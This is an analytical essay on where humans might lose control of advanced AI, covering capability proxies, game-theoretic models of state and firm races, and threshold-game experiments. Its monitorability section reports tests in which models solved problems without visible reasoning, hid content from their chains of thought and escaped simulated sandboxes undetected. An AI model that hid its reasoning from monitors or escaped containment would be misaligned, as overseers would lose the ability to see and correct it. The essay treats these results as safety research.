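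The most serious doubt is whether the tests resemble real work. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR itself describes its tasks as "cleaner" than most paid work, because a program can score them and they don't involve other people. In November, METR added tasks that need more judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

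Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's tests with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Any difference in growth rate between the tests and real work matters more than the size of this gap. A factor of 33 is only about five doublings, so if AI improved as fast at real work as on the tests, it would reach the same horizon about 18 months later. Naam argues that it is improving more slowly at real work, at least at OpenAI between June and October, which would make the delay longer.

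Even a perfect measurement of a model's time horizon wouldn't locate the danger threshold. A model that can work for a month might be safe if people could watch and stop it, and one that can work for only a day might be dangerous if it is very good at breaking into computers.

### The share of research that AI does

For those who expect control to fail through recursive self-improvement, the share of AI research done by AI looks like the most relevant proxy for danger, but it is also the hardest to define. Benzinga reported in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) that in August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development but wrote a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products. The research could therefore be a quarter automated or mostly automated, depending on whether we measure who leads the work or who writes the code.

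Progress also may not be much faster even if AI does a high share of the work. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, all the work would get done at most ten times faster. Anthropic already has such a bottleneck, because its engineers can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

Researchers have tried to estimate the effect on speed from observable data. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the new code is as good as the old and no more verbose, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

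Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the other direction. She starts from METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled and asks how much faster the researchers must be working:

1. Progress comes from training compute and better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve about two to three times as fast to double the total.
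2. Better methods come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and the computing power stays the same, the gain equals the square root of the increase in work. Improving methods two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much work.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more work. She settles on roughly ten times.

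In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that their best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October, which is close to Cotra's result. But METR treated those polls as very loose evidence, and each step of Cotra's calculation depends on an assumption that she calls uncertain. Her calculation is most useful for showing how much the measures can differ, since staff could be ten times as productive while the company's progress only doubled.

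### Monitorability

Monitorability is closer to control than the other stand-ins, because people can't easily correct a system if they can't tell what it is doing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has been measuring it in pre-release tests of models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI report that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

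*AI learns "mental arithmetic" and can evade monitoring?* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng, describes tests in which researchers asked models to solve mathematics problems without writing down any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the tests solved only problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes or less. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have nothing to read while the model worked this way.

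Researchers also told models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* found that models had little ability to do this, and described that as good for safety. By December, the newest models were better at it, but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words.

In a third test, AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version without safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

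These results show what models can do when told to, but AISI has no figures on how often they hide their reasoning in ordinary use. Being able to monitor a model also doesn't guarantee control, since people may see exactly what it is doing and be unable to stop it. Verma (2026) says in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that laboratories responded to the summer's incidents by locking systems down, but that their ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with what models can do.

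Falling monitorability also affects where the threshold is, whereas the other stand-ins only show how far AI has advanced towards it. If people need to catch misbehaviour to stay in control, weaker monitoring lowers the threshold, and a developer could end up above it without training a more capable model.

### Different readings of one developer

Better access to a developer's data doesn't necessarily settle how fast AI is advancing. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. The two organisations still described Anthropic's pace differently.

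Anthropic's public risk report of August said that the speed-up from AI was less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

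The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, and it mattered only because a limit happened to lie between them. One honest person can report a measurement as just under a limit while another reports the same measurement as practically at it, and the choice may depend on the consequences of crossing the limit.

METR's estimate was also wide. It judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. A year's progress at the old pace would take about nine months at 1.3 times that pace and four months at 3 times.

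METR's main measurement was a composite of many benchmarks, on which the scores of Anthropic's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two explanations for the lower figure. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

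The people with the most information also disagreed with one another. METR's team wasn't unanimous, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the acceleration came from AI. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations". Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't judge those interpretations.

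Readers of the published version were also divided. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, called it the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years. Mowshowitz was surprised only that others hadn't expected it. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. All three had seen much the same public evidence beforehand, so their expectations probably differed because they had different ideas about how AI research works.

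Experts who agree on a conclusion may still disagree about the evidence for it. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and accepted that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found that the report didn't establish this. The staff survey was too small and poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

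### Why the estimates differ

An assessor who knows why two experts disagree can sometimes bring them closer together. The experts may, for example, define control differently. One who defines it as the ability to contain a system may say that people still have control after the incidents of 2026, because they contained every one. One who defines it as knowing what a system is doing may say that people are already losing it. The assessor can ask both for estimates about the same concrete event, such as a model copying itself to an outside computer and running there unnoticed for a month. If their estimates match, they disagreed only about the definition of control.

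Different models of AI progress are harder to reconcile. Anthropic thinks most progress comes from small improvements, which AI is increasingly good at finding, so automating routine work could produce most of the progress. Someone who thinks progress depends on rare insights would expect the same automation to achieve much less. New data may not settle this quickly, because both sides would predict rapid gains on well-specified tasks. They would differ on whether AI can choose good research directions, so tests of that judgement are more informative than another coding benchmark.

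Experts also have different evidence, and sharing it should narrow their disagreement. People inside a laboratory see models months before the public does, and outsiders may misunderstand what the laboratory publishes. For example, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Goldstein reported this as a model running its own operating code 52 times faster. Anthropic had warned against reading the result as a real speed-up in training, because the size of the speed-up depends on how much the starting code can be improved.

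Experts' interests influence what they say and release. Scientific American points out that Anthropic called for the option of a pause within days of filing confidentially to sell shares to the public, and the critics it quotes suspected a business strategy. A laboratory can gain by making its models sound powerful or by reporting that they are still below a limit. Sceptics have interests too. LeCun, for example, has founded a company to develop an alternative to language models. An assessor can't remove these biases, but can give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest and to forecasts that others can check.

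Experts' agreement may also be less independent than it seems. If ten of them rely on METR's time horizons and the horizons turn out to be misleading, all ten will be wrong. Adding more experts who rely on the same measurements doesn't reduce the uncertainty much.

### Combining the estimates

Suppose three experts place the danger threshold on a common capability scale, which for this example has no upper limit. The first is sure the threshold lies between 20 and 40, the second between 50 and 90, and the third between 100 and 200. Each considers every level within their own range equally likely, and the assessor trusts all three equally.

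A developer that compromises by stopping at the average of the three ranges' midpoints has about a 61% chance of having crossed the threshold. The midpoints are 30, 70 and 150, so the developer stops at about 83. If the first expert is right, it has certainly crossed the threshold. If the second is right, it has crossed with a probability of 33/40, or about 83%. If the third is right, it is safe. The overall chance is the average of 100%, 83% and 0%.

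The assessor can instead combine the experts' full distributions and then choose an acceptable risk. To keep the chance of crossing the threshold to 10%, the developer has to stop at 26. Only the first expert thinks the threshold could be that low, with a 30% chance that it lies between 20 and 26. That expert's distribution has a third of the weight, so the combined chance is 10%.

| How the developer chooses its stopping point | Stopping point | Chance of having crossed |
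|---|---|---|
| Average of the three midpoints | 83 | 61% |
| Level with even odds in the combined distribution | 70 | 50% |
| Average of the lowest levels the experts think possible | 57 | 39% |
| Level with a 10% risk in the combined distribution | 26 | 10% |

Averaging the experts' lowest levels still leaves a 39% chance of disaster, even though no expert thinks the threshold could be below the bottom of their own range. This is because the average of 20, 50 and 100 is well above the first expert's entire range. Averaging treats the disagreement as noise around a shared answer, but these experts have incompatible views, and at most one of them can be right. Assessors should therefore combine the opinions as probability distributions and choose a single number only at the end.

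One objection is that the most alarmed expert sets the limit. In the example, the limit of 26 depends entirely on the first expert's range. Without that expert, the developer could go to 58 at a 10% risk. Anyone who wanted a lower limit could get one by exaggerating the danger, and a government that wants to race could dismiss the method as giving pessimists a veto.

This is partly because, for a developer that will accept only a small chance of crossing the threshold, the lowest credible estimates have to matter most. Averaging can also let one expert dominate, in this case the one with the highest estimate. If the third expert's range were 1,000 to 2,000, the 10% limit would stay at 26, but the average of the midpoints would rise from 83 to 533. The other two experts would both be certain that a developer stopping at 533 had crossed the threshold.

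The alarmed expert's influence also depends on how certain they are. A range of 20 to 40 is a very strong claim, because it rules out any chance that people could keep control above 40. If the expert were less certain and gave a range of 20 to 120, the 10% limit would rise to 50. An assessor should therefore question every expert about the upper end of their range as well as the lower end, and ask what evidence rules out higher levels.

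The assessor could also weight the experts unequally. If the first expert had a weight of 20% and the others shared the rest equally, the limit would be 30. With a weight of 5%, it would be 54. Past forecasts give some basis for choosing weights. Someone who correctly predicted how fast AI would improve may deserve more trust, but predicting when control will fail is a different skill, and nobody has a record of doing it.

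Experience can also change the weights. Suppose a developer reaches 30 and people are clearly still in control. The first expert gave this only a 50% chance, while the others were certain of it, so the first expert's weight should fall from a third to a fifth. This correction works only if a loss of control would be visible by then. If models can hide what they are doing, or the harm takes a year to appear, the developer may reduce the first expert's weight even though that expert is right.

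## Predicting how close to the threshold rival states will go

A developer with no rivals could combine the experts' estimates, choose a risk it can accept and stop there. A state with a rival may go further, because stopping early means falling behind. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help explain what pushes rivals further and what holds them back, but it can't predict exactly how much risk a real country will take, because nobody knows how much its government values winning or fears catastrophe.

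### An example with two states

The two-state example uses invented numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. Each state chooses how far to develop AI, on a capability scale from 0 to 100. Surviving at capability 0 is worth 60 to a state. Each point of capability adds 1, each point of lead over the rival adds another 1, and each point behind the rival subtracts 1. If either state's AI gets out of control, both states get 0.

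The danger depends on the higher of the two levels, since a single uncontrollable system could ruin both states. If one state stops at 30 and the other at 20, and people can still control AI at 30, the leader gets 60 + 30 + 10 = 100 and the other gets 60 + 20 − 10 = 70. If people lose control at 30, both get 0, including the state that stopped at 20.

Now suppose both states know that the danger threshold is exactly 50. Up to that level, each point carries no risk and is worth 2 to a state (1 for the capability and 1 for its effect on the lead). A state that went one point further would lose everything. Both therefore go to 50 and stop, and each ends up with 110.

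Racing to the edge is harmless in this case. Both states do much better than if they had never advanced, and a lone developer would also have stopped at 50. A bigger reward for leading wouldn't make either state go further, because a state that goes to 51 doesn't survive to benefit from its lead. These results depend on both states knowing the threshold and agreeing about it, and on ruin being certain just above it.

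### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Suppose instead that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, so the risk at level x is again x/100. For a lone developer, the expected value is (60 + x) × (1 − x/100). This is 60 at level 0, rises to 64 at level 20 and is back to 60 at level 40. At level 20, one more point would add 1 with a probability of 80%, which raises the expected value by 0.8. It would also add a 1% chance of losing the 80 the developer has by then, which lowers the expected value by 0.8. These cancel, so the lone developer stops at 20 and accepts a 20% risk.

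Two rivals would also do best if both stopped at 20, where each would have the same expected value of 64. But if one state stays at 20, the other can do better by going to 40. It would then get 60 + 40 + 20 = 120 if it survived, and a 60% chance of 120 is worth 72. The state that stayed at 20 now faces twice the risk, and its 60% chance of 60 is worth only 36.

That state's best reply is to go to 45, which raises its expected value to 60.5. The other state would then go slightly further, to about 46, and the steps get smaller until both are at about 47. To find the exact level, call it c and compare what a state gains and loses from one more point when both are at c:

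1. The point adds 2 if people keep control, so the expected gain is 2 × (1 − c/100).
2. The point also adds a 1% chance of losing 60 + c, so the expected cost is (60 + c)/100.
3. The two are equal when 200 − 2c = 60 + c, which gives c = 140/3, or about 46.7.

At that level, there is a 47% chance of catastrophe and each state has an expected value of about 57, less than the 60 each would have had if neither had advanced. Yet neither can do better by stopping earlier on its own, because the other state's level would still determine the risk and the state that stopped would also be behind.

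Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own. In the two-state example, 47 is the lowest level at which both states can settle, but every higher level is an equilibrium too. If a state is sure that its rival will go to 70, it gains no safety by stopping at 50, so it might as well match the rival. If both go to 70, each has an expected value of only 39. A prediction of 47 is therefore the mildest this model allows, and it assumes that neither state expects the other to be reckless.

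### How the prize for leading moves the stopping point

Each point of lead can be worth more or less than one point of value. If it is worth k, one more point of capability adds 1 + k, and the same comparison gives a stopping level of (40 + 100k)/(2 + k).

| Value of each point of lead | Level where both stop, and percentage risk of catastrophe | Expected value for each state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 64 |
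| 0.5 | 36 | 61 |
| 1 | 47 | 57 |
| 2 | 60 | 48 |
| 3 | 68 | 41 |

Both states move closer to ruin to win the prize for leading, but they finish level, so neither wins it. If a point of lead is worth more than two thirds of a point, both end up worse off than if neither had advanced.

An assessor should therefore find out why a government wants advanced AI. A government that mainly wants economic growth and better medicine will get most of that whether or not it leads, so it belongs near the top of the table. A government that believes the leader will dominate everyone else belongs near the bottom, and will probably accept far more risk even if both governments estimate the threshold to be in the same place.

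### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the oldest of the main formal models of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. The danger comes from carelessness, and the model has no capability threshold. Each team has a randomly set capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster.

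Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, but thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose two teams have full enmity, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. At that level, cutting safety slightly further would raise a team's chance of winning, but the greater risk of disaster if it won would exactly offset that gain.

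If everyone knows both capabilities, the stronger team can afford only as much safety as it has lead. With any more, the weaker team could overtake it by dropping all its precautions. The average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to 67%. The formulas give these results for other cases:

| Case | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | Chance of disaster if everyone knows every capability |
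|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 50% | 67% |
| Three teams, full enmity | 67% | 75% |
| Two teams, half the enmity | 0% | 42% |

Teams in this model are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities, a result Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. This is a weak reason for keeping AI progress secret, because AI companies constantly test their own models, so complete ignorance isn't realistic. If teams already know their own capabilities, learning their rivals' can make them either safer or less safe, depending on how hostile they are to each other and how much they can gain by skimping on safety. Rivals who learn that their capabilities are far apart may also feel less pressure to race.

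### Whether rivals can see each other stop

Knowing whether a rival has stopped, as distinct from knowing how capable it is, can make a race safer. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. They suggest that the model may also apply to states. As in the two-state example, the danger depends only on the leader's level, and disaster occurs as if the technology had crossed an unknown threshold.

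Fudenberg and Koh show that if each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level. At that level, one more step would add as much to a firm's risk of disaster as to its profits, even if its rival stayed where it was. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, because going on alone is no longer worth the risk. With the numbers from the two-state example, this upper limit is again 47, and the lower limit, where a firm would stop if its rival had never started, is 35.

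When each state can see the other stop, the worst results therefore cannot happen, such as both going to 70 only because each expects the other to. If news of a stop arrives too slowly, those results become possible again, and in some equilibria neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

Trust matters in a similar way. Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival is a type that never stops. When trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, the firms might stop immediately or race until disaster. Faster detection can even do harm at this level of trust, because a firm loses less by continuing until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If detection becomes faster still, stopping early can be stable again.

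This means that information about each other's AI models is less useful to the United States and China if neither can tell when the other has ended a training programme. The theoretical model also treats stopping as permanent, whereas a real laboratory could start again the following week.

### When safety research moves the threshold

A threshold can rise as safety research improves, as Amodei's position implies. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of AI development at any time, with a threshold that rises at a steady rate slower than the fastest possible development. The firms are in no danger while both stay at or below the threshold. Once either goes above it, disaster could happen at any moment, and the risk may grow with how far above it the firm is.

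The firms can pace themselves by staying exactly at the threshold as it rises, or they can race past it. Their choice depends on how large the risk is:

- If the risk is low, racing pays whatever the other firm does, and they can't sustain pacing.
- If the risk is moderate, both would rather pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race as well. Either result is stable.
- If the risk is high, a firm does better by slowing down at least briefly even when its rival races, so constant racing by both isn't stable.

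The moderate range exists because a firm loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. Suppose each point of a firm's own capability raises its profits by about 2%, and each point of its rival's lowers them by 1%. A firm then loses 2% of its profits for each point it gives up alone, but only 1% if its rival gives up a point too. The risk can be high enough to justify losing 1% but too low to justify losing 2%.

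Both firms may race past this threshold even though they know where it is. In the two-state example, a known threshold stopped both states because crossing it meant immediate ruin. Here, a firm that crosses may profit for some time before disaster, and may hope that safety research catches up first. A government that expects to lose control gradually could think the same way, so even an agreed and accurate estimate of the threshold might not stop it from crossing.

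Faster safety research makes pacing more likely in this model, since the firms give up less growth by staying at the threshold. Hidden progress makes pacing less likely, because a firm that develops models internally for a long time before its rival finds out can build a lead that lasts even after the rival responds. In part of the moderate range, pacing is stable only if the delay before discovery is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR, working inside the laboratories, could shorten it.

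Safety research doesn't help in every model, however. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that making a powerful technology somewhat safer can tempt rivals to deploy it when they would otherwise have used a weaker version or waited. The improvement then does less good than expected, or even makes disaster more likely. The models differ largely because safety research achieves different things in each. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, it raises the level up to which AI is completely safe, so firms can advance that far without risk. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, it reduces the risk of deploying a technology that is still dangerous.

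### Whether a shared catastrophe restrains anyone

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a worse catastrophe would not make states more careful. In Tan's model, two states decide whether to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every kind of human mental work. The first to deploy takes nearly all the benefit, but if the AI is misaligned, both suffer the same loss.

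Suppose the benefit is worth 30, deployment costs 10, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and each state would lose 100 in a catastrophe. Each state's expected loss from catastrophe is then 20. The state that deploys first can expect 24 − 10 − 20 = −6, while the other state can expect −20. Deploying first is better by 14, so both states hurry to deploy, although each would have 0 if neither did.

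If the catastrophe caused a loss of 1,000 instead, the two results would be −186 and −200. Deploying first would still be better by 14, because both results include the same loss, which cancels out. Tan uses "suicide region" for the range of benefits for which states deploy even though they expect to lose by it. With these numbers, the range is 12.5 to 37.5 when the loss from a catastrophe is 100, and 12.5 to 262.5 when it is 1,000.

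Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that refrains from striking first can expect to survive. That state therefore becomes more reluctant to strike as the expected damage from war grows. In the AGI race, a state that waits is still exposed to its rival's mistakes.

The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison assumes that one of the two states will deploy in any case. A state that could rely on its rival to wait would compare −6 with 0 and wait too. Tan partly accepts this when discussing a more hopeful paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* by Abraham, Kavner and Moon. It finds that cooperation can be stable if the harm from misalignment is greater than the advantage of being first. According to Tan, the paper describes states that can still choose whether to race, whereas the suicide region applies once a race is under way and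 a rival's acceleration is the default.

Both situations occur in the two-state example. A state whose rival is certain to go to 70 faces a 70% risk whether it stops at 30 or at 70, so the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to its choice. But a state level with its rival adds to the danger by going further, so a worse catastrophe gives it a reason to stop. If catastrophe is worth −80 to each state instead of 0, the lowest level at which both can settle falls from 47 to 20. If it is worth −140, neither has to advance at all.

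*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) works out how bad a catastrophe has to be before a moratorium on superintelligence serves a state's own interest. Each of two states either races, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses development to make it safe. Racing makes a state more likely to win against a rival that pauses. The paper measures the harm of a catastrophe relative to the benefit of winning safely, so a harm of 2 means that the catastrophe is twice as bad as winning safely is good.

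For two equally capable states, with a winner who takes everything and little doubt about how to build superintelligence, their formulas give two important levels:

- If the cost is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If it is between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it expects the other to pause, and race if it expects the other to race.
- If it is above 8.9, each will pause even if the other races.

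Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers the two levels to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then does less to improve a state's chance of winning. A smaller advantage for the winner also lowers them.

Most people would probably say that human extinction is more than nine times as bad as winning a technology race is good. If governments agreed and believed in the 15% risk, the model predicts that they would pause without a treaty. They haven't paused, so they probably think that the risk is lower, that the likely catastrophe is milder, or that losing to the rival would be close to ruin. An assessor could try to find out which of these a government believes, because changing each belief would take different evidence.

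Roussel and colleagues think a moratorium is becoming more plausible because concern about AI is rising. They cite expert statements, public opinion surveys and the network of government safety institutes that formed after 2023. However, the polls for which they give figures on public concern are mainly American, and a mutual pause requires the Chinese government to be worried too. The American government's view is also hard to infer from public opinion, given how dismissive Trump has been of the risk of extinction.

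### How a gap between rivals changes the risk

Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that a race is most dangerous when it is close. When everyone's capability is known, the leader can use its whole lead to work on safety, so a large lead makes disaster unlikely. If this were always true, export controls that held China back would make the world safer, as long as American developers used the extra time for safety.

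Stafford and colleagues find that a gap can also increase the danger. In their model, a state that is behind can deploy its inferior technology immediately or wait until it understands it better. If it is far behind or not very hostile to the leader, it waits, and the race becomes more dangerous if it catches up. If it is very hostile and has a reasonable chance of winning with its current technology, it deploys immediately. Catching up would then make it more careful, because it could compete without taking such large risks.

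The two models differ mainly in whether the weaker side can win. When capabilities are public in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the strongest team always wins, so the others have no reason to take a desperate gamble. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a weaker state may succeed before the leader does. Since it would rather lose than cause a disaster, it takes the gamble only if it dislikes losing enough and its chance of winning is high enough.

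Roussel and colleagues describe a similar danger, which they call subversion. Their formulas imply that if the leader would have a 95% chance of winning when both states behave the same way, pausing can make sense for it even if its rival races. But the rival sees the pause as an opportunity and keeps racing unless it thinks a catastrophe would be about four times as bad as winning would be good.

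A large US lead over China may give the United States room to be careful, but it may also give China a reason to take more risks. To judge which effect is stronger, an assessor needs to know how many months the lead is and also whether the state that is behind could gain a decisive advantage with a less capable or less tested system, for example by using it in a cyberattack. If it couldn't, it is more likely to wait.

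### Whether winning is worth much

Racing is attractive only if the winner gets something valuable that the loser doesn't. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions usually used to justify an American race to superintelligence are also reasons against it. These assumptions are that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put survival first. If the advantage is decisive, rivals have reason to start a war before anyone gets it. Losing control of a system powerful enough to provide it would be very dangerous, and the system could also undermine liberal democracy in the country that built it. A state that puts survival first should therefore want to avoid such a race.

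They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to stop if the other stops, and races only because it fears the other won't. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so promises to stop aren't credible.

The two-state example can resemble a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, depending on how bad the catastrophe is. In its basic form, it is close to a prisoner's dilemma at low levels, because a state gains by moving ahead of a rival that stays at 20. If catastrophe is worth −140, it becomes a trust dilemma, in which neither state wants to advance if the other stays at 0, but each would advance if it expected the other to.

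Katzke and Futerman's conclusion depends on states caring much more about survival than about their position relative to rivals. They may be right about most governments, but some leaders might regard living under a rival's domination as hardly better than death. A government with such leaders would be willing to race even though it puts survival first.

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that winning would bring the decisive advantage that advocates of racing expect. If they are right, Tan's result also weakens, because it depends on the loser getting almost nothing. In Tan's model, a follower who was sure of getting half the benefits would have no reason to deploy first, and both states would again weigh the benefits against the risk of catastrophe. Tan therefore recommends agreements to share the gains from AGI and financial penalties for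 deploying AI without a safety certificate.

Doubts about control also reduce the value of winning. In the two-state example, a lead is worth something only if people keep control, and at 47 the chance of that is barely better than even. A government that imagines what it would do with superintelligence may forget to allow for this and so overestimate the lead's value.

### What the models leave out

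These models mostly treat a state as a single decision-maker with consistent aims. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that real policy comes from many smaller contests. They give the example of a ruling party that wants to win the next presidential election. The party may gain from a popular AI boom before the vote, while the worst of the danger comes after it. Domestic politics could also slow development if voters became frightened enough to punish a government for racing.

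A state also does not directly choose how far to go when several companies develop AI on its territory. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts a larger share into speed, and the risk of disaster rises. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

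A government might thus want to stop at one level while competition among its own companies pushes development to another. In the two-state example, a company that earns extra profit by beating a domestic competitor has a larger prize for leading than its government does. An assessor would also have to judge whether officials could stop the leading company in time.

Predictions also depend on whether states choose once or repeatedly. The two-state example and the work of Roussel and colleagues both assume that states choose once, but real governments can revise their plans as they see new models or a rival's behaviour. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is closer to this because it treats the race between the United States and China as a series of interactions. Repeated interactions allow rivals to reward restraint, but also give them more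 chances to move a little closer to the threshold.

Mistaken beliefs are perhaps the most serious omission. Roussel and colleagues assume that both states know how bad a catastrophe would be. In the two-state example, both states also have the same correct estimate of how likely each threshold is. When rivals' estimates differ, the more optimistic rival may determine how much danger both face.

States can also be wrong about whose AI is safer, since each can believe its own is and at most one can be right. Tan considers a state that believes its own AI is more likely to be safe than its rival's. That state thinks deploying first would make a catastrophe less likely, so the worse the catastrophe would be, the more it wants to hurry. If it gives its own system a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's 70%, a catastrophe with a loss of 100 adds 20 to the apparent value of being first.

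A mistake about a rival's intentions can be just as harmful. If a state wrongly expects its rival to go to 70, it has reason to go there itself, and once it has started, the rival has reason to follow.

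## What experiments show about groups facing an unknown threshold

Game-theoretic models assume that states calculate their interests correctly. People may trust each other more than a calculation would justify, or take bigger risks, so economists and psychologists have tested how groups behave when a shared disaster lies past a threshold. Most of their experiments are about climate change or fishing, but AI rivals face a similar choice. Each player gains by holding back less, and everyone suffers if the group holds back too little.

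### How a threshold game works

In a typical threshold game, each player gets some money and decides how much to put into a common fund. If the fund reaches a threshold, players keep the rest of their money. Otherwise they all lose most of it, including those who gave generously. Contributing stands for restraint, such as cutting emissions or stopping AI development early.

Milinski and colleagues (2008) ran an influential early experiment, described in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Groups of six students started with €40 each and could give €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. They knew the group had to collect €120, half of their combined money. If it failed, they lost the money they had kept with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group.

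At a 90% risk, a player who gave nothing in a failing group would keep €4 on average, while one who gave a fair share in a successful group would keep €20. Even so, only half of these groups reached the target, and the others narrowly missed it. Giving nothing was worth €20 on average at a 50% risk, the same as giving a fair share and succeeding, and €36 at a 10% risk. Groups facing these lower risks generally failed. The players couldn't communicate, which may explain why some groups missed a target that they all knew and had good reason to reach.

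### Not knowing where the threshold is, or how bad crossing it would be

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let players communicate and compared uncertainty about where the threshold was (location uncertainty) with uncertainty about how much players would lose by missing it (damage uncertainty).

The experiment had 400 students in 40 groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and up to ten expensive chips at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost a further sum. Each student also had €20 that they couldn't spend, so that nobody would lose their own money. Before buying, each student proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, but neither was binding.

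Some groups knew they needed 150 chips and would otherwise lose €15 each. Others knew the threshold but not the loss, which could be from €10 to €20. A third set knew the loss but not the threshold, which could be from 100 to 200 chips. The last set knew neither. A computerised wheel determined the unknown numbers after everyone had chosen.

| What players didn't know | Average target proposed (chips) | Average total bought (chips) | Groups that avoided the loss |
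|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

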